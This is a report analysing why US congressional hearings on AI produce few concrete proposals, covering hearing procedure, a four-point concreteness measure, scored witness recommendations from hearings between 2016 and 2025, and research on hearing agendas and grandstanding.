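# Why legislative hearings on AI produce few concrete proposals

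## What a legislative hearing does and what counts as a concrete proposal

A hearing is a committee session at which invited witnesses testify and answer members' questions. National legislatures have held hearings on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016, and few of the proposals raised there have become law. This may be because hardly anyone at the hearings proposes anything definite, because legislators later drop the definite proposals that witnesses make, or because committees call the hearings for some purpose other than writing law. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how hearings work and having a fixed definition of a proposal.

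The US Congress is a well-documented case. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed*, counted 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. The two chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, leave most of the detailed work to committees that specialize in particular subjects. A member of the majority party chairs each committee, and the leader of its minority party members is called the ranking member.

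### How a hearing runs

A committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue in detail, and the chair picks which bills and subjects get its time. House rules require a week's public notice of the hearing's date, place and subject, though the committee can vote to waive the notice, and the chair can shorten it for good cause if the ranking member agrees. According to the service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), two members make a quorum for taking testimony, so a hearing can go ahead with most of the committee absent.

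Witnesses testify only by invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends each witness a formal letter stating the hearing's purpose and subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committees generally try to hear a range of views but may choose witnesses from one side only, and they sometimes invite a celebrity to attract press coverage. Most people accept gladly because testifying publicizes their opinions, and committees can subpoena those who refuse.

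The minority party on a House committee may call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of its committee members request it before the hearing ends. The minority rarely uses this rule, which dates from a 1970 reform act. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes it as a backstop, since the two parties normally negotiate and the majority invites some of the minority's choices. Even when the minority invokes the rule, the chair sets the date and decides whether its witnesses testify individually or as a panel. The chair therefore has a large say in which proposals are heard.

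A House hearing on online harms, titled "The World Wild Web" and held on March 26, 2025, gives an idea of the usual scale. The majority's staff announced it to members two days earlier in a memorandum, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2025). Four people testified: two from organizations that campaign against sexual exploitation or help missing and exploited children, one from a think tank, and a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

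The chair opens the hearing with a statement on the subject, and the ranking member and sometimes others add their own. Each witness then speaks briefly. The full argument is in a longer written statement, which House committees generally want a day or two in advance so staff can summarize it and draft questions. Witnesses from outside government must disclose related federal grants and contracts, payments from foreign governments, and positions such as directorships in organizations with an interest in the subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), few committees put witnesses under oath except in investigations.

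In the House, every member who wants to may then question each witness for five minutes, which leaves little time to work through the details of a rule. Members of the two parties usually alternate, by seniority or by order of arrival. House rules also allow a committee to give selected members up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties, and to let its professional staff question witnesses for up to an hour as well. After the hearing, members may send questions for the record, which witnesses answer in writing, and the committee may print the answers with the transcript. House committees usually publish their transcripts, although no rule strictly requires it.

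Anyone who counts proposals using only the webcast or the posted testimony may miss some. A witness may put a detailed recommendation in the written statement and never mention it aloud, or supply it weeks later in answer to a follow-up question. The webcast shows the whole session but not the written material, and the testimony that Senate committees post online often leaves out the questions and answers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees*. Only the full printed record is close to complete, and only if the committee chose to include the later answers.

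### Kinds of hearing and what they are for

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) divides hearings into four types:

- Legislative hearings gather information on the subject of one or more bills, including bills that nobody has written yet.
- Oversight hearings review how the executive branch is carrying out existing policy.
- Investigative hearings usually look into alleged wrongdoing by officials or private parties.
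- Nomination hearings, which only the Senate holds, examine the president's candidates for office.

The types of hearing overlap. Senators use nomination hearings to ask how a candidate would run an agency, and an investigation may lead to a bill. Even a legislative hearing does not oblige the committee to draft legislation or vote on it.

Hearings of any of these types can also be classified in two other ways. The first is by whether there is a bill. A referral hearing concerns a specific bill that has been sent to the committee, while a non-referral hearing has a subject but no bill. Ban and colleagues treat the choice as a sign of what the chair wants, since a chair without a bill has not yet taken a public position and is free to explore. They find that the choice affects which witnesses the committee invites. The second is by the question under discussion, as in *The Issue Dynamics of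 Congressional Capacity* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2020). A problem-focused hearing examines whether an issue needs action. A solution-focused hearing takes the problem as given and weighs the costs and benefits of a particular bill or regulation, and an implementation-focused hearing examines how an existing policy is working.

MacDonald (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, read the chairs' opening statements at 365 hearings of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, sampled at random from 1969 to 2018. He left out hearings on bills. In about 46 percent of the sample, the main aim was to scrutinize a federal agency. In another 45 percent, the chair described a problem or issue without mentioning any agency's conduct. Most of the rest focused on a problem and looked at an agency only in passing, and a handful promoted a government program.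 MacDonald's examples of purely exploratory hearings include a "Disrupter Series" of nine in 2015 and 2016 on new technologies and their effects on markets. His figures cover one committee and rely on the aims chairs stated, which may be incomplete. Still, they suggest that hearings are not mainly for drafting legislation.

Hearings can also publicize a bill or an issue to colleagues, reporters and voters, and Ban and colleagues point out that committees use witnesses to promote their party's agenda. Strict rules govern which committee receives a bill, but a chair has much more freedom to hold a hearing without a bill. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner argue in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* that enterprising chairs use this freedom to claim future jurisdiction over new issues and to push reluctant rival committees into acting. AI lends itself to such claims because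 it affects commerce, defense, employment and criminal law.

A hearing called to question an agency or claim jurisdiction over an issue may produce no proposals and still achieve what its chair wanted. A lack of proposals is stronger evidence that a hearing failed when the committee was looking for a remedy.

### From bill to law, with or without a hearing

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, though witnesses and lobby groups may suggest one, and attorneys in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel help turn ideas into statutory language. In the House, the Speaker then refers the bill to the committee or committees with jurisdiction, and the Senate has a similar process. The committee may hold a hearing. If the chair wants the bill to advance, the next step is a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on. Chairs rarely schedule a markup unless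 they expect to win that vote.

Most bills that reach the House floor go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. Most others come up under terms set for the particular bill and need only a simple majority. In the Senate, a single objection can block quick passage, and ending debate on a contested bill usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If all this doesn't happen within the two-year Congress in which the bill was introduced, its sponsors must start again.

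Members call the full sequence of referral, hearing, markup, committee report and floor debate "regular order". In *The “Regular Order”*, Oleszek writes that many regard it as the best way to make law, but that party leaders now hold much of the power that committees once had as gatekeepers. Hearings are optional for nearly all bills. Lewallen and colleagues cite the 2017 tax law, which Congress passed after five weeks without a hearing on the bill, although a Senate committee had held several hearings on the general idea of tax revision in earlier years. The Wilson Center's *Weak Committees Empower the Partisans* counts House bills that were debated under terms tailored to the bill and reached the floor without a committee report. Their share of all bills debated under such terms rose from 14 percent in 1995 to 28 percent in 2009–10 and 30 percent in the part of the next Congress that the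 count covers. A bill without a report may still have had a hearing, so these figures are better evidence that committees are losing control of bills than that hearings are disappearing.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, an AI-related law, took an equally untidy route. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them on request. The Senate and its Commerce Committee had both passed the bill unanimously in the previous Congress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Klobuchar Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’ Unanimously Passes*, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. In the new Congress, the Senate took the bill from the committee on February 13, 2025, and passed it the same day without objection (Congressional Record, 2025).

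The House followed a more conventional process. Its version of the bill dated from January 22, and the "World Wild Web" hearing came two months later, nearly six weeks after the Senate had voted. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved the bill on April 8 by 49 votes to 1. Its report, *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2025), lists the March session as a hearing used to develop or consider the bill. The House passed the Senate's bill by 409 to 2 on April 28, and it became law on May 19, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 146* page. The hearing may have helped persuade House members, but it cannot have been the source of the proposal, which was already in print.

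### A four-point measure of concreteness

People who complain that a hearing was vague seldom say how precise it should have been, so this report gives a proposal one point for each of four elements it specifies: the actor, the required action, the scope or trigger (to whom or when the duty applies), and the enforcer or penalty. A concrete proposal has all four. The table scores three invented statements.

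| Invented statement | Actor | Action | Scope or trigger | Enforcer or penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We need guardrails on AI." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "AI developers should publish the results of their safety tests." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Any company that trains an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must first get a license from a federal AI regulator, which may fine companies that do not." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

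The middle statement identifies a duty and who would bear it, but not which models need testing, when the results are due, or what happens to a developer that publishes nothing. "Congress must act" would score 0, because Congress has to pass every federal statute and the phrase doesn't specify what this one would require.

The removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act scores 4. Websites and apps that host users' content (the actor) must take down an intimate image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies (the action). They have 48 hours to comply after the person shown makes a valid request. The FTC enforces the rule.

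This measure is the report's own and has no standing in Congress or in political science. It suits rules that impose duties better than it suits spending. A plan to fund a research center, for example, may have no natural enforcer and could still be usable with a score of 3. Most importantly, the measure scores how specific a proposal is, not how good it is. A licensing threshold would earn its point even if it were so high that no company ever reached it, or so low that it caught every student project. A witness who says that the evidence does not yet support any rule scores 0, but may be giving the best advice at the hearing.

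The score describes wording at one moment. What becomes of a proposal is a separate matter, with four outcomes that are easy to run together:

1. Proposal voiced: a witness or member recommends some course of action, in speech or in writing, however loosely.
2. Proposal specified: someone supplies all four elements.
3. Bill introduced: a member of Congress submits the idea as legislation.
4. Law enacted: both chambers pass the same text, and the president signs it, lets it take effect unsigned or loses a veto fight.

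These do not always come in this order. A member may introduce a bill before any hearing, and drafting attorneys may take a remark worth 1 point and make it precise months later. We therefore can't tell from a count of enacted laws whether witnesses offered anything specific. When a law follows a hearing, someone has to trace its text back to the testimony before crediting the hearing.

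## What has been proposed at AI hearings in the US Congress since 2016

### Hearings from 2016 to 2026

On November 30, 2016, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a hearing of the Senate subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Cruz's office, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), described it as the first hearing in Congress to deal only with AI. It was a non-referral hearing, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) announced it as a "broad overview" of the technology. The senators had plenty of policy ideas to draw on, because the White House had published a report with 23 recommendations on AI seven weeks earlier.

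Several other committees held hearings on AI over the next few years. Another Senate subcommittee examined machine learning on December 12, 2017, in the hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). In 2018, a House Oversight subcommittee held a series of three AI hearings, and two House Science subcommittees met jointly on June 26 for the hearing published as the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A Senate Armed Services subcommittee heard testimony on the Defense Department's AI projects on March 12, 2019.

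AI hearings became more frequent in 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT had made AI familiar to the public. Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16. The full House Science Committee met on June 22, and its chairman, Frank Lucas, said he expected it to hold several more AI hearings before that Congress ended, according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Two Senate subcommittees held AI hearings on September 12, as Miller noted in *Transcript* (2023). At a Senate Homeland Security Committee hearing on November 8, experts urged senators to regulate AI, as the news site Tech Policy Press reported in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*. A House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the White House's AI policy on December 6.

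On June 4, 2024, members of both chambers met for the Joint Economic Committee's hearing *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*. On June 4, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's subcommittee on communications held a hearing published as *AI in the Everyday* (2025). Brett Guthrie, the full committee's chair, said there that AI was one of the committee's top priorities for the year and that it had already held multiple subcommittee hearings on the subject. In mid-January 2026, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on the White House's AI Action Plan.

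### Counts and transcript studies

No reliable source gives the number of AI hearings in each Congress, and members speak loosely about it. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in June 2025 that there had been "numerous" AI hearings since the new Congress began in January. The number is hard to establish partly because it isn't clear what to count. Guthrie arrived late that day because he had been at another hearing, on robocalls, which might also count because phone companies use AI to block them. Members and witnesses also spent much of the AI hearing itself on broadband subsidies and radio spectrum, which a strict count might leave out.

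The closest available source for a proper count is CoCoHD, the Congress Committee Hearing Dataset, which Hiray and colleagues released in 2024. It holds 32,697 hearing records from 86 committees, from 1997 to 2024. To test it, the team labeled about 1,000 sentences by hand, trained language models on the labels, and used the models to measure the Energy and Commerce Committee's stance on fossil fuels. A researcher could use the same method to find AI hearings and track how members talk about them. Measuring concreteness would be harder, because the four elements of a single proposal may be spread across several sentences, or across spoken and written statements.

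Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, did a narrower study of the AI testimony Congress heard in 2023. Its backers have a stake in the rules the witnesses were discussing, so its reading of the testimony needs checking against the transcripts. Leach's study, discussed in the section on witnesses, covers only the Senate. No published study appears to have scored all the AI hearings for concreteness.

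### Scores for four hearings

The four-point measure can still be tried on a few transcripts. The 2016 scores below use three witnesses' written statements: *Statement of Greg Brockman*, from an OpenAI cofounder; Horvitz's *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the head of a Microsoft research lab; and the statement of Moore (2016), then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. The June 2023 scores cover the opening statements of the first two of five witnesses, as transcribed in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023): Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, and Shahin Farshchi, a partner at the venture capital firm Lux Capital. The December 2023 scores cover everything that five witnesses said aloud in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024). The June 2025 scores cover the four opening statements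 and the answers to the first three members who asked questions.

The four hearings were hand-picked, so the results are an illustration, not a statistical finding. Republicans chaired all four. The sample omits the Judiciary hearing at which Altman testified, which included a good deal of discussion about regulation. The 2016 witnesses have an advantage because their scores come from written statements. The scores exclude witnesses' later answers to questions for the record.

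A request for money gets the actor point only if the witness names the agency that would run the program. "The government" is too vague to earn the point, unless the proposal concerns how every federal agency buys or uses AI. A proposal can get the scope point only if it includes a definite action for the scope to limit. The score depends on the witness's own words, not on the contents of any bill or report the witness mentions.

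| Hearing | Recommendation | Actor | Action | Scope or trigger | Enforcer or penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2016 | Moore: governments, industry and citizens should work together on "smart regulations" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nov. 2016 | Horvitz: governments should open their datasets to researchers and citizens "where appropriate" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nov. 2016 | Moore: multiyear grants to keep the top 100 researchers in universities | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
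| Nov. 2016 | Brockman: the National Science Foundation (NSF) should allow higher salaries on federal academic grants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| June 2023 | Farshchi: authorize and fund the National AI Research Resource | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| June 2023 | Matheny: fund research on three named problems in AI safety | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| June 2023 | Matheny: companies must report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
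| June 2023 | Matheny: federal contracts must make cloud providers screen customers before they train large models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Dec. 2023 | Kate Goodloe, software industry association BSA: new safeguards for companies that develop and deploy high-risk AI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dec. 2023 | Daniel Ho, Stanford law professor: "parties" must report harms that AI causes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
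| Dec. 2023 | Goodloe: the government's use and purchase of AI must follow an existing federal risk framework | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Dec. 2023 | Ross Nodurft, Alliance for Digital Innovation: the White House budget office should let agencies that review an AI system accept a summary of its training data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| June 2025 | Chip Pickering, trade association INCOMPAS: "permitting reform" for data centers, networks and energy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
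| June 2025 | Ronnie Vasishta, chipmaker NVIDIA: support research and continued innovation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Pickering: a temporary halt to state regulation of AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| June 2025 | Asad Ramzanali, Vanderbilt University: restart two stalled programs for internet access and digital skills | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The recommendations in these rows differ in precision, so an average would be meaningless. Apart from the contract terms that Matheny proposed, no recommendation in the sampled testimony includes an enforcer or a penalty. Research grants don't need an enforcer, but a duty to report to the government does, and a witness who doesn't suggest one leaves the choice to the committee and its drafting attorneys. That may be a sensible division of labor, but expert advice would be useful because the choice of enforcer has a large effect on what a law costs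 and who will oppose it.

### Requests for research money

In 2016 the recommendation senators heard most often was to fund basic research, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). The choice of witnesses partly explains this. The panel included Brockman, Horvitz, Moore and a scientist from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and every witness either did research or ran an organization that depended on it. Cruz asked whether Elon Musk was right to fear that AI developers were "summoning the demon". The witnesses saw no imminent threat but agreed it was time to start thinking about the dangers.

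Brockman asked the government only to "maintain or increase" its AI research funding, which any budget without a cut would satisfy. That request scores 1. He had the figures to make it more precise. The federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and he cited a White House economist's evidence that the ideal level of funding for basic research in general was two to four times the actual level. His suggestion about salaries scores 3 because it identifies the agency, the change and the people affected. It would score lower if the measure counted how firmly a witness asks, because he said only that the NSF "could explore" it.

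Moore was similarly tentative about his proposed grants for the top 100 researchers, which he said the country "may wish to consider". He wanted them because companies were hiring professors away from universities, leaving fewer people to train the next generation. He didn't say which agency would choose the researchers or how much each would get. He also backed an Open Knowledge Network, a public store of machine-readable facts from science, business and medicine that AI developers could build on. He wrote that this would need "a relatively limited investment" but didn't give a sum.

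The score most open to objection is the 1 for the National AI Research Resource, which is meant to give researchers computing power and data that only large companies can otherwise afford. Farshchi told the House Science Committee that training the most advanced models cost more than $100 million, and he worried that startups were becoming dependent on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing power. In December, Ho asked the House Oversight Committee for the same resource and named the bill that would authorize it, the CREATE AI Act. Under the rules above, naming the bill adds nothing to his score, which is unfair to witnesses who make a specific proposal by citing a bill. Citing a finished bill may be one of the most useful things a witness can do, because someone has already written down who acts and who is eligible.

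### Duties on AI companies

Matheny's testimony in June 2023, as Hendrix transcribed it, comes closest to the language of a statute. The last of his five options was aimed at the misuse of advanced systems and included a requirement that companies report very large training runs, for example those of more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total roughly measures the computing used to train a model. A company can calculate whether it has crossed that threshold. But Matheny didn't specify which agency would receive the reports or what would happen to a company that didn't report, so the proposal scores 3.

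Matheny also proposed adding conditions to federal contracts with cloud computing providers, which rent out the machines many developers use to train their models. The contracts would require providers to carry out "know your customer" screening, the kind of identity check banks do, before anyone trains a large model on their machines. He proposed similar terms for contracts with AI developers, along with security requirements to prevent the theft of models.

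The cloud proposal's score of 4 is generous because it relies on two inferences. Matheny didn't mention an enforcer, but the agency that signs a contract can hold the provider to its terms. He didn't define "large" either, so the point for scope assumes that the figure of 10²⁶ from his previous suggestion still applies. Without either inference, the proposal would score 2. He was even vaguer about risk assessments before training and safety tests before release, which he wanted for "very large" models without saying how large.

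Four months later, on October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that partly overlapped with Matheny's proposals. Members and witnesses told the House Oversight Committee that the order required companies to notify the government when they were developing powerful new systems and to share the results of safety tests, and required cloud providers to report certain transactions with foreign customers. The White House could have taken these ideas from sources other than his testimony, but the order shows that proposals of this kind were specific enough for a government to adopt, and that it could adopt them without a vote in Congress.

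Ho's proposal for reporting AI harms is less complete. He wanted a mandatory system modeled on those for medical devices and cybersecurity incidents, so that regulators could learn which dangers were real before writing rules. His examples of harm included wrongful loan denials, biased hiring software and malfunctioning self-driving cars. The proposal earns the point for scope because a harm triggers the duty to report. But the law would differ depending on whether "parties" means the company that built the hiring software, the employer that used it, or both, and the term could mean any of these.

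Ho was much clearer about what Congress should avoid. Altman had suggested to senators in May that the government license developers of powerful models. Ho said this would be wrong for general-purpose models, because limiting development to a few licensed companies would hinder safety research and concentrate power. Advice against a policy earns no points, though anyone drafting a bill could follow it.

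The two requests in Goodloe's statement differed greatly in precision. She asked Congress to make the government follow the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a set of voluntary practices for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. This request scores 3. For private companies, she asked for "new safeguards" on high-risk AI but didn't say in her spoken statement what they should be. A lobbyist for software companies may have reasons to be more exact about the government's duties than about her members' duties, but we can't tell from the testimony alone whether this explains the difference.

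### Changes to a document already written

The December 2023 hearing produced several recommendations that score 3, and many of them were suggested edits to draft guidance on how federal agencies should use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had published the draft, and the public comment period had closed the day before the hearing. The witnesses could therefore object to specific definitions and proposed requirements.

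Nodurft, whose association represents companies that sell technology to the government, went through the draft almost clause by clause. The guidance placed extra requirements on AI that affected people's safety or rights. He wanted OMB to define the safety category by harms such as death or serious physical injury, and the rights category by harms that existing law already covered, such as discrimination. He also asked it to exempt some cybersecurity tools and to set up a repository so that agencies could reuse each other's test documents. Goodloe worried that two agencies could read the same definitions and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

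Ho objected to a provision that would let people opt out of AI and have a human review their case instead. He pointed out that the Postal Service has used machines to read handwritten zip codes since 1965, and that opting out would mean hiring thousands of people to read digits. He wanted the requirement adjusted to the level of risk but didn't say which programs should keep it. His advice scores 2 because he identified the document and the change but not a clear scope.

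Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist at Harvard and the minority's witness, went beyond the draft and wanted federal agencies to meet a minimum standard for high-risk uses of AI. For example, an agency could have to determine whether an AI system performs better than an equal investment in improving the current system. It would also need a plan for finding biases, by methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Her proposal scores 3, but the point for scope depends on the undefined phrase "high-risk".

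Most of these requests went to OMB, which could have accepted all of them without legislation. A tally of bills or laws would omit them, along with Samuel Hammond's suggestion that Congress request a survey of which federal jobs were most exposed to automation. Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, didn't say who should conduct the survey, so his suggestion scores 2.

Some advice stayed general even when a text was available. Ho's first recommendation was that Congress support strong leadership from the White House and from the chief AI officers whom agencies were appointing. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whom these officers should report to, and suggested each agency's chief information officer. Ho replied that it depended on the resources that officer had. Connolly told him to think about it when he got back to Stanford, "because this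 matters". He said an earlier law on federal computing had dealt with the same problem, when 24 agencies had about 250 people between them with the title of chief information officer. Ho may have been right that no single answer suited every agency, but his recommendation still scored 0.

### A pause on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. By June this ban was the most definite AI proposal under discussion, and it came up repeatedly at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing that was officially about AI in communications. Pallone said it would block state laws on election deepfakes and on the use of AI in health care, housing and employment, with no national bill ready to replace them.

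Two of the four witnesses came mainly to explain technology, and members who wanted to understand it had reason to be satisfied with both. Vasishta described how AI could make wireless networks more efficient and help American companies regain a lead in network equipment. Jim Shea, who runs the 48-person company DeepSig, explained how software can learn to separate phone signals from interference. Shea made no recommendation in his opening statement, but he thanked the committee for helping to create a fund that had given his company three grants.

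Pickering, a former Republican member of the committee, supported the pause on state laws. His association represents network, energy and technology companies, and he argued that a thousand different state actions could slow investment. He called for a "pause or temporary moratorium" without saying how long it should last, so the idea scores 2 in the table. Assuming he meant the ten years in the House bill would raise the score to 3. His more specific requests had little to do with AI. For example, he asked Congress to stop taxing the grants that companies receive under a $42 billion program to extend broadband.

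Ramzanali opposed the pause. He compared state AI laws to the laws states passed in the nineteenth century to stop railroads from charging farmers more than large shippers. Congress had later written similar protections into federal law, whereas the House bill would remove state AI protections without replacing them. He briefly suggested that Congress invest in research, support startups and revive bipartisan work on privacy and children's safety, and left the details to his written testimony.

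Pickering argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework for AI, so much of his case depended on what the framework would contain. He praised the recommendations of a bipartisan House group on AI but didn't go through them. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Hudson, asked him how to make sure that any new rules were reasonable and didn't stifle innovation. Pickering said his only recommendation was to "use maximum competition to achieve your objective", which scores 0.

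## Agendas: hearings on a problem and hearings on a bill

Witnesses were more specific in December 2023 than in June 2025 partly because the agendas differed. A witness at a hearing on a bill can object to a definition, ask for a higher threshold or suggest another enforcer, while a witness asked whether AI endangers jobs can answer thoroughly without recommending anything. If most hearings on a technology are about problems, we should expect few concrete proposals, even from capable witnesses who are trying to help.

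### Four decades of hearings

To measure how often committees hold each kind of hearing, Lewallen and colleagues classified 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of all congressional committee hearings in those years. They excluded Senate hearings on nominations. They recorded each hearing's purpose (problem, solution or implementation) and stance, working mainly from published summaries of the hearings and testimony. A "positional" hearing presents only one side of a debate. An "exploratory" hearing presents more than one side, or analysis without the witness's opinion. Even one witness who disagrees with the rest is enough to make a hearing exploratory.

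The table shows their results for all issues together and for five of the twenty issues they studied.

| Issue | Hearings | Average witnesses | Solution-focused | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All issues | 21,830 | 11 | 44% | 69% |
| Public lands and water | 1,562 | 11 | 61% | 70% |
| Defense | 2,873 | 9 | 47% | 81% |
| Science and technology | 309 | 8 | 31% | 71% |
| Banking and commerce | 1,872 | 9 | 30% | 55% |
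| International affairs | 584 | 6 | 21% | 73% |

Science and technology hearings examined proposed solutions less often than average, as did hearings on health, crime and commerce, all at 30 percent. But the solution-focused share of science and technology hearings fell faster than that of any other issue, by about 4 percentage points with each two-year Congress. Twelve of the nineteen issues with enough hearings to show a trend had significant declines.

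The direction of that trend is more reliable than its size. The 309 hearings over twenty Congresses averaged about 15 per Congress, so one extra hearing on a bill could move the share by six or seven points. A steady fall of 4 points per Congress would total 76 points over the period, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 31 percent unless most of the hearings came late. The data end six years before Cruz's first AI hearing, and many AI hearings would probably belong under defense or commerce anyway.

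In an interview with Grossmann (2021), *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy?*, Lewallen attributes the wider retreat from legislation in committees to a change in how bills are referred. In the 1970s, Congress began to allow the referral of one bill to several committees. The committees competed by holding hearings on legislation, because the winner could lead the later negotiations. After Republicans won the House in 1994, they let the Speaker name a primary committee for each such bill, which left the others with little to gain from holding a hearing on it.

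Lewallen also mentions the growth of federal spending, which gives committees more programs to supervise. But he finds that the number of hearings on oversight and other nonlegislative business has stayed about the same since the 1980s. Their share rose because committees held fewer hearings on legislation. The number of substantive laws Congress passes has also changed little since the 1980s, apart from a dip between 2011 and 2016, so a decline in hearings on bills doesn't have to mean a decline in lawmaking.

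A hearing on a bill doesn't guarantee that anyone examines it, either. Lewallen and colleagues describe a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on a human trafficking bill that reached the Senate floor in March 2015. Four senators and four campaigners spoke in favor, none in much detail. Just before floor debate was due to start, Democrats noticed a provision limiting spending on abortion that had been in the text for two months. The resulting fight held up other Senate business before the bill passed 99 to 0. A witness with a reason to read the bill critically might have found the provision while the committee could still deal with it quietly.

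### Hearings that claim a subject

Talbert and colleagues tested whether chairs use hearings without a bill to claim new issues. They analyzed every committee hearing on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking from 1945 to 1986 and interviewed committee staff. They found that committees' control over these subjects shifted considerably over time, and that hearings without a bill were particularly important when a chair wanted to redefine an issue or move into another committee's territory.

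Committee chairs can claim an issue by redefining it because most issues fit several committees. A chair who can present pesticides as a danger to health, for example, has grounds to discuss them even if farming bills go to another committee. Chairs have reason to seek jurisdiction because it can have a "tremendous impact" on which policies emerge (King 1994). A first hearing that yields no recommendations may still help the committee get the bill later.

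The spread of AI hearings across committees in 2025 fits this account. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified to three House committees in about two months. According to R Street, the Science Committee wanted to discuss the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, Energy and Commerce wanted to discuss regulation, and Oversight wanted to discuss the government's own use of AI. In September, the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) listed four more hearings by four different committees, on state laws, chatbots, the economy and finance.

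This is weak evidence that the committees were competing for jurisdiction, because each already had a plausible interest in its chosen topic. Showing that a chair wanted to claim AI would require something like the staff interviews that Talbert and colleagues conducted. The number of committees still matters for proposals, because a witness who wants one national framework for AI must persuade several chairs, each of whom may be responsible for only part of it.

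### Problems invite speeches

Members grandstand more when they have no proposal to discuss. In *The politics of problems versus solutions*, Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) compared grandstanding across types of hearing in a sample from 1997 to 2016, using a score that reflects whether members make political statements or ask substantive questions. Problem-focused hearings scored about 0.65 points higher on average than solution-focused ones and about 1.4 points higher than implementation-focused ones, according to their summary for a London School of Economics blog.

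One explanation for the gap is that weighing a proposal and defining a problem require different kinds of information. People weighing a particular proposal look for experts on its consequences. People still deciding what the problem is take in a wider range of views, and politicians can use that stage to show voters how they differ from their opponents. Hearings on the economy, social welfare, education and civil rights, which tend to divide the parties, had relatively high scores.

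In the same research, science and technology hearings had the lowest average grandstanding score of any issue, so grandstanding alone can't explain a shortage of proposals there. This counts against the idea that AI hearings lack proposals because members spend them making speeches. Members can ask serious questions about how a technology works, get good answers, and still finish with nothing to put in a bill.

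Lewallen, Park and Theriault warn that technology may be becoming more partisan as Congress turns to online speech and recommendation algorithms. They cite a Senate hearing on January 31, 2024, about children's safety on social media, where Senator Lindsey Graham told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he had "blood on [his] hands". Some senators promoted particular bills, but the hearing was about the problem.

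### May 2025: a hearing after the vote

On May 21, 2025, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation with no bill formally attached. The R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* includes the three policy questions from the majority's staff memo. The first was how far differing state laws were undermining American competitiveness. The second was what lessons the European Union's AI Act offered as a "cautionary tale", and the third was what the risks were of letting China get ahead. The second assumes much of its answer, and all three are about a problem rather than what a federal rule should contain.

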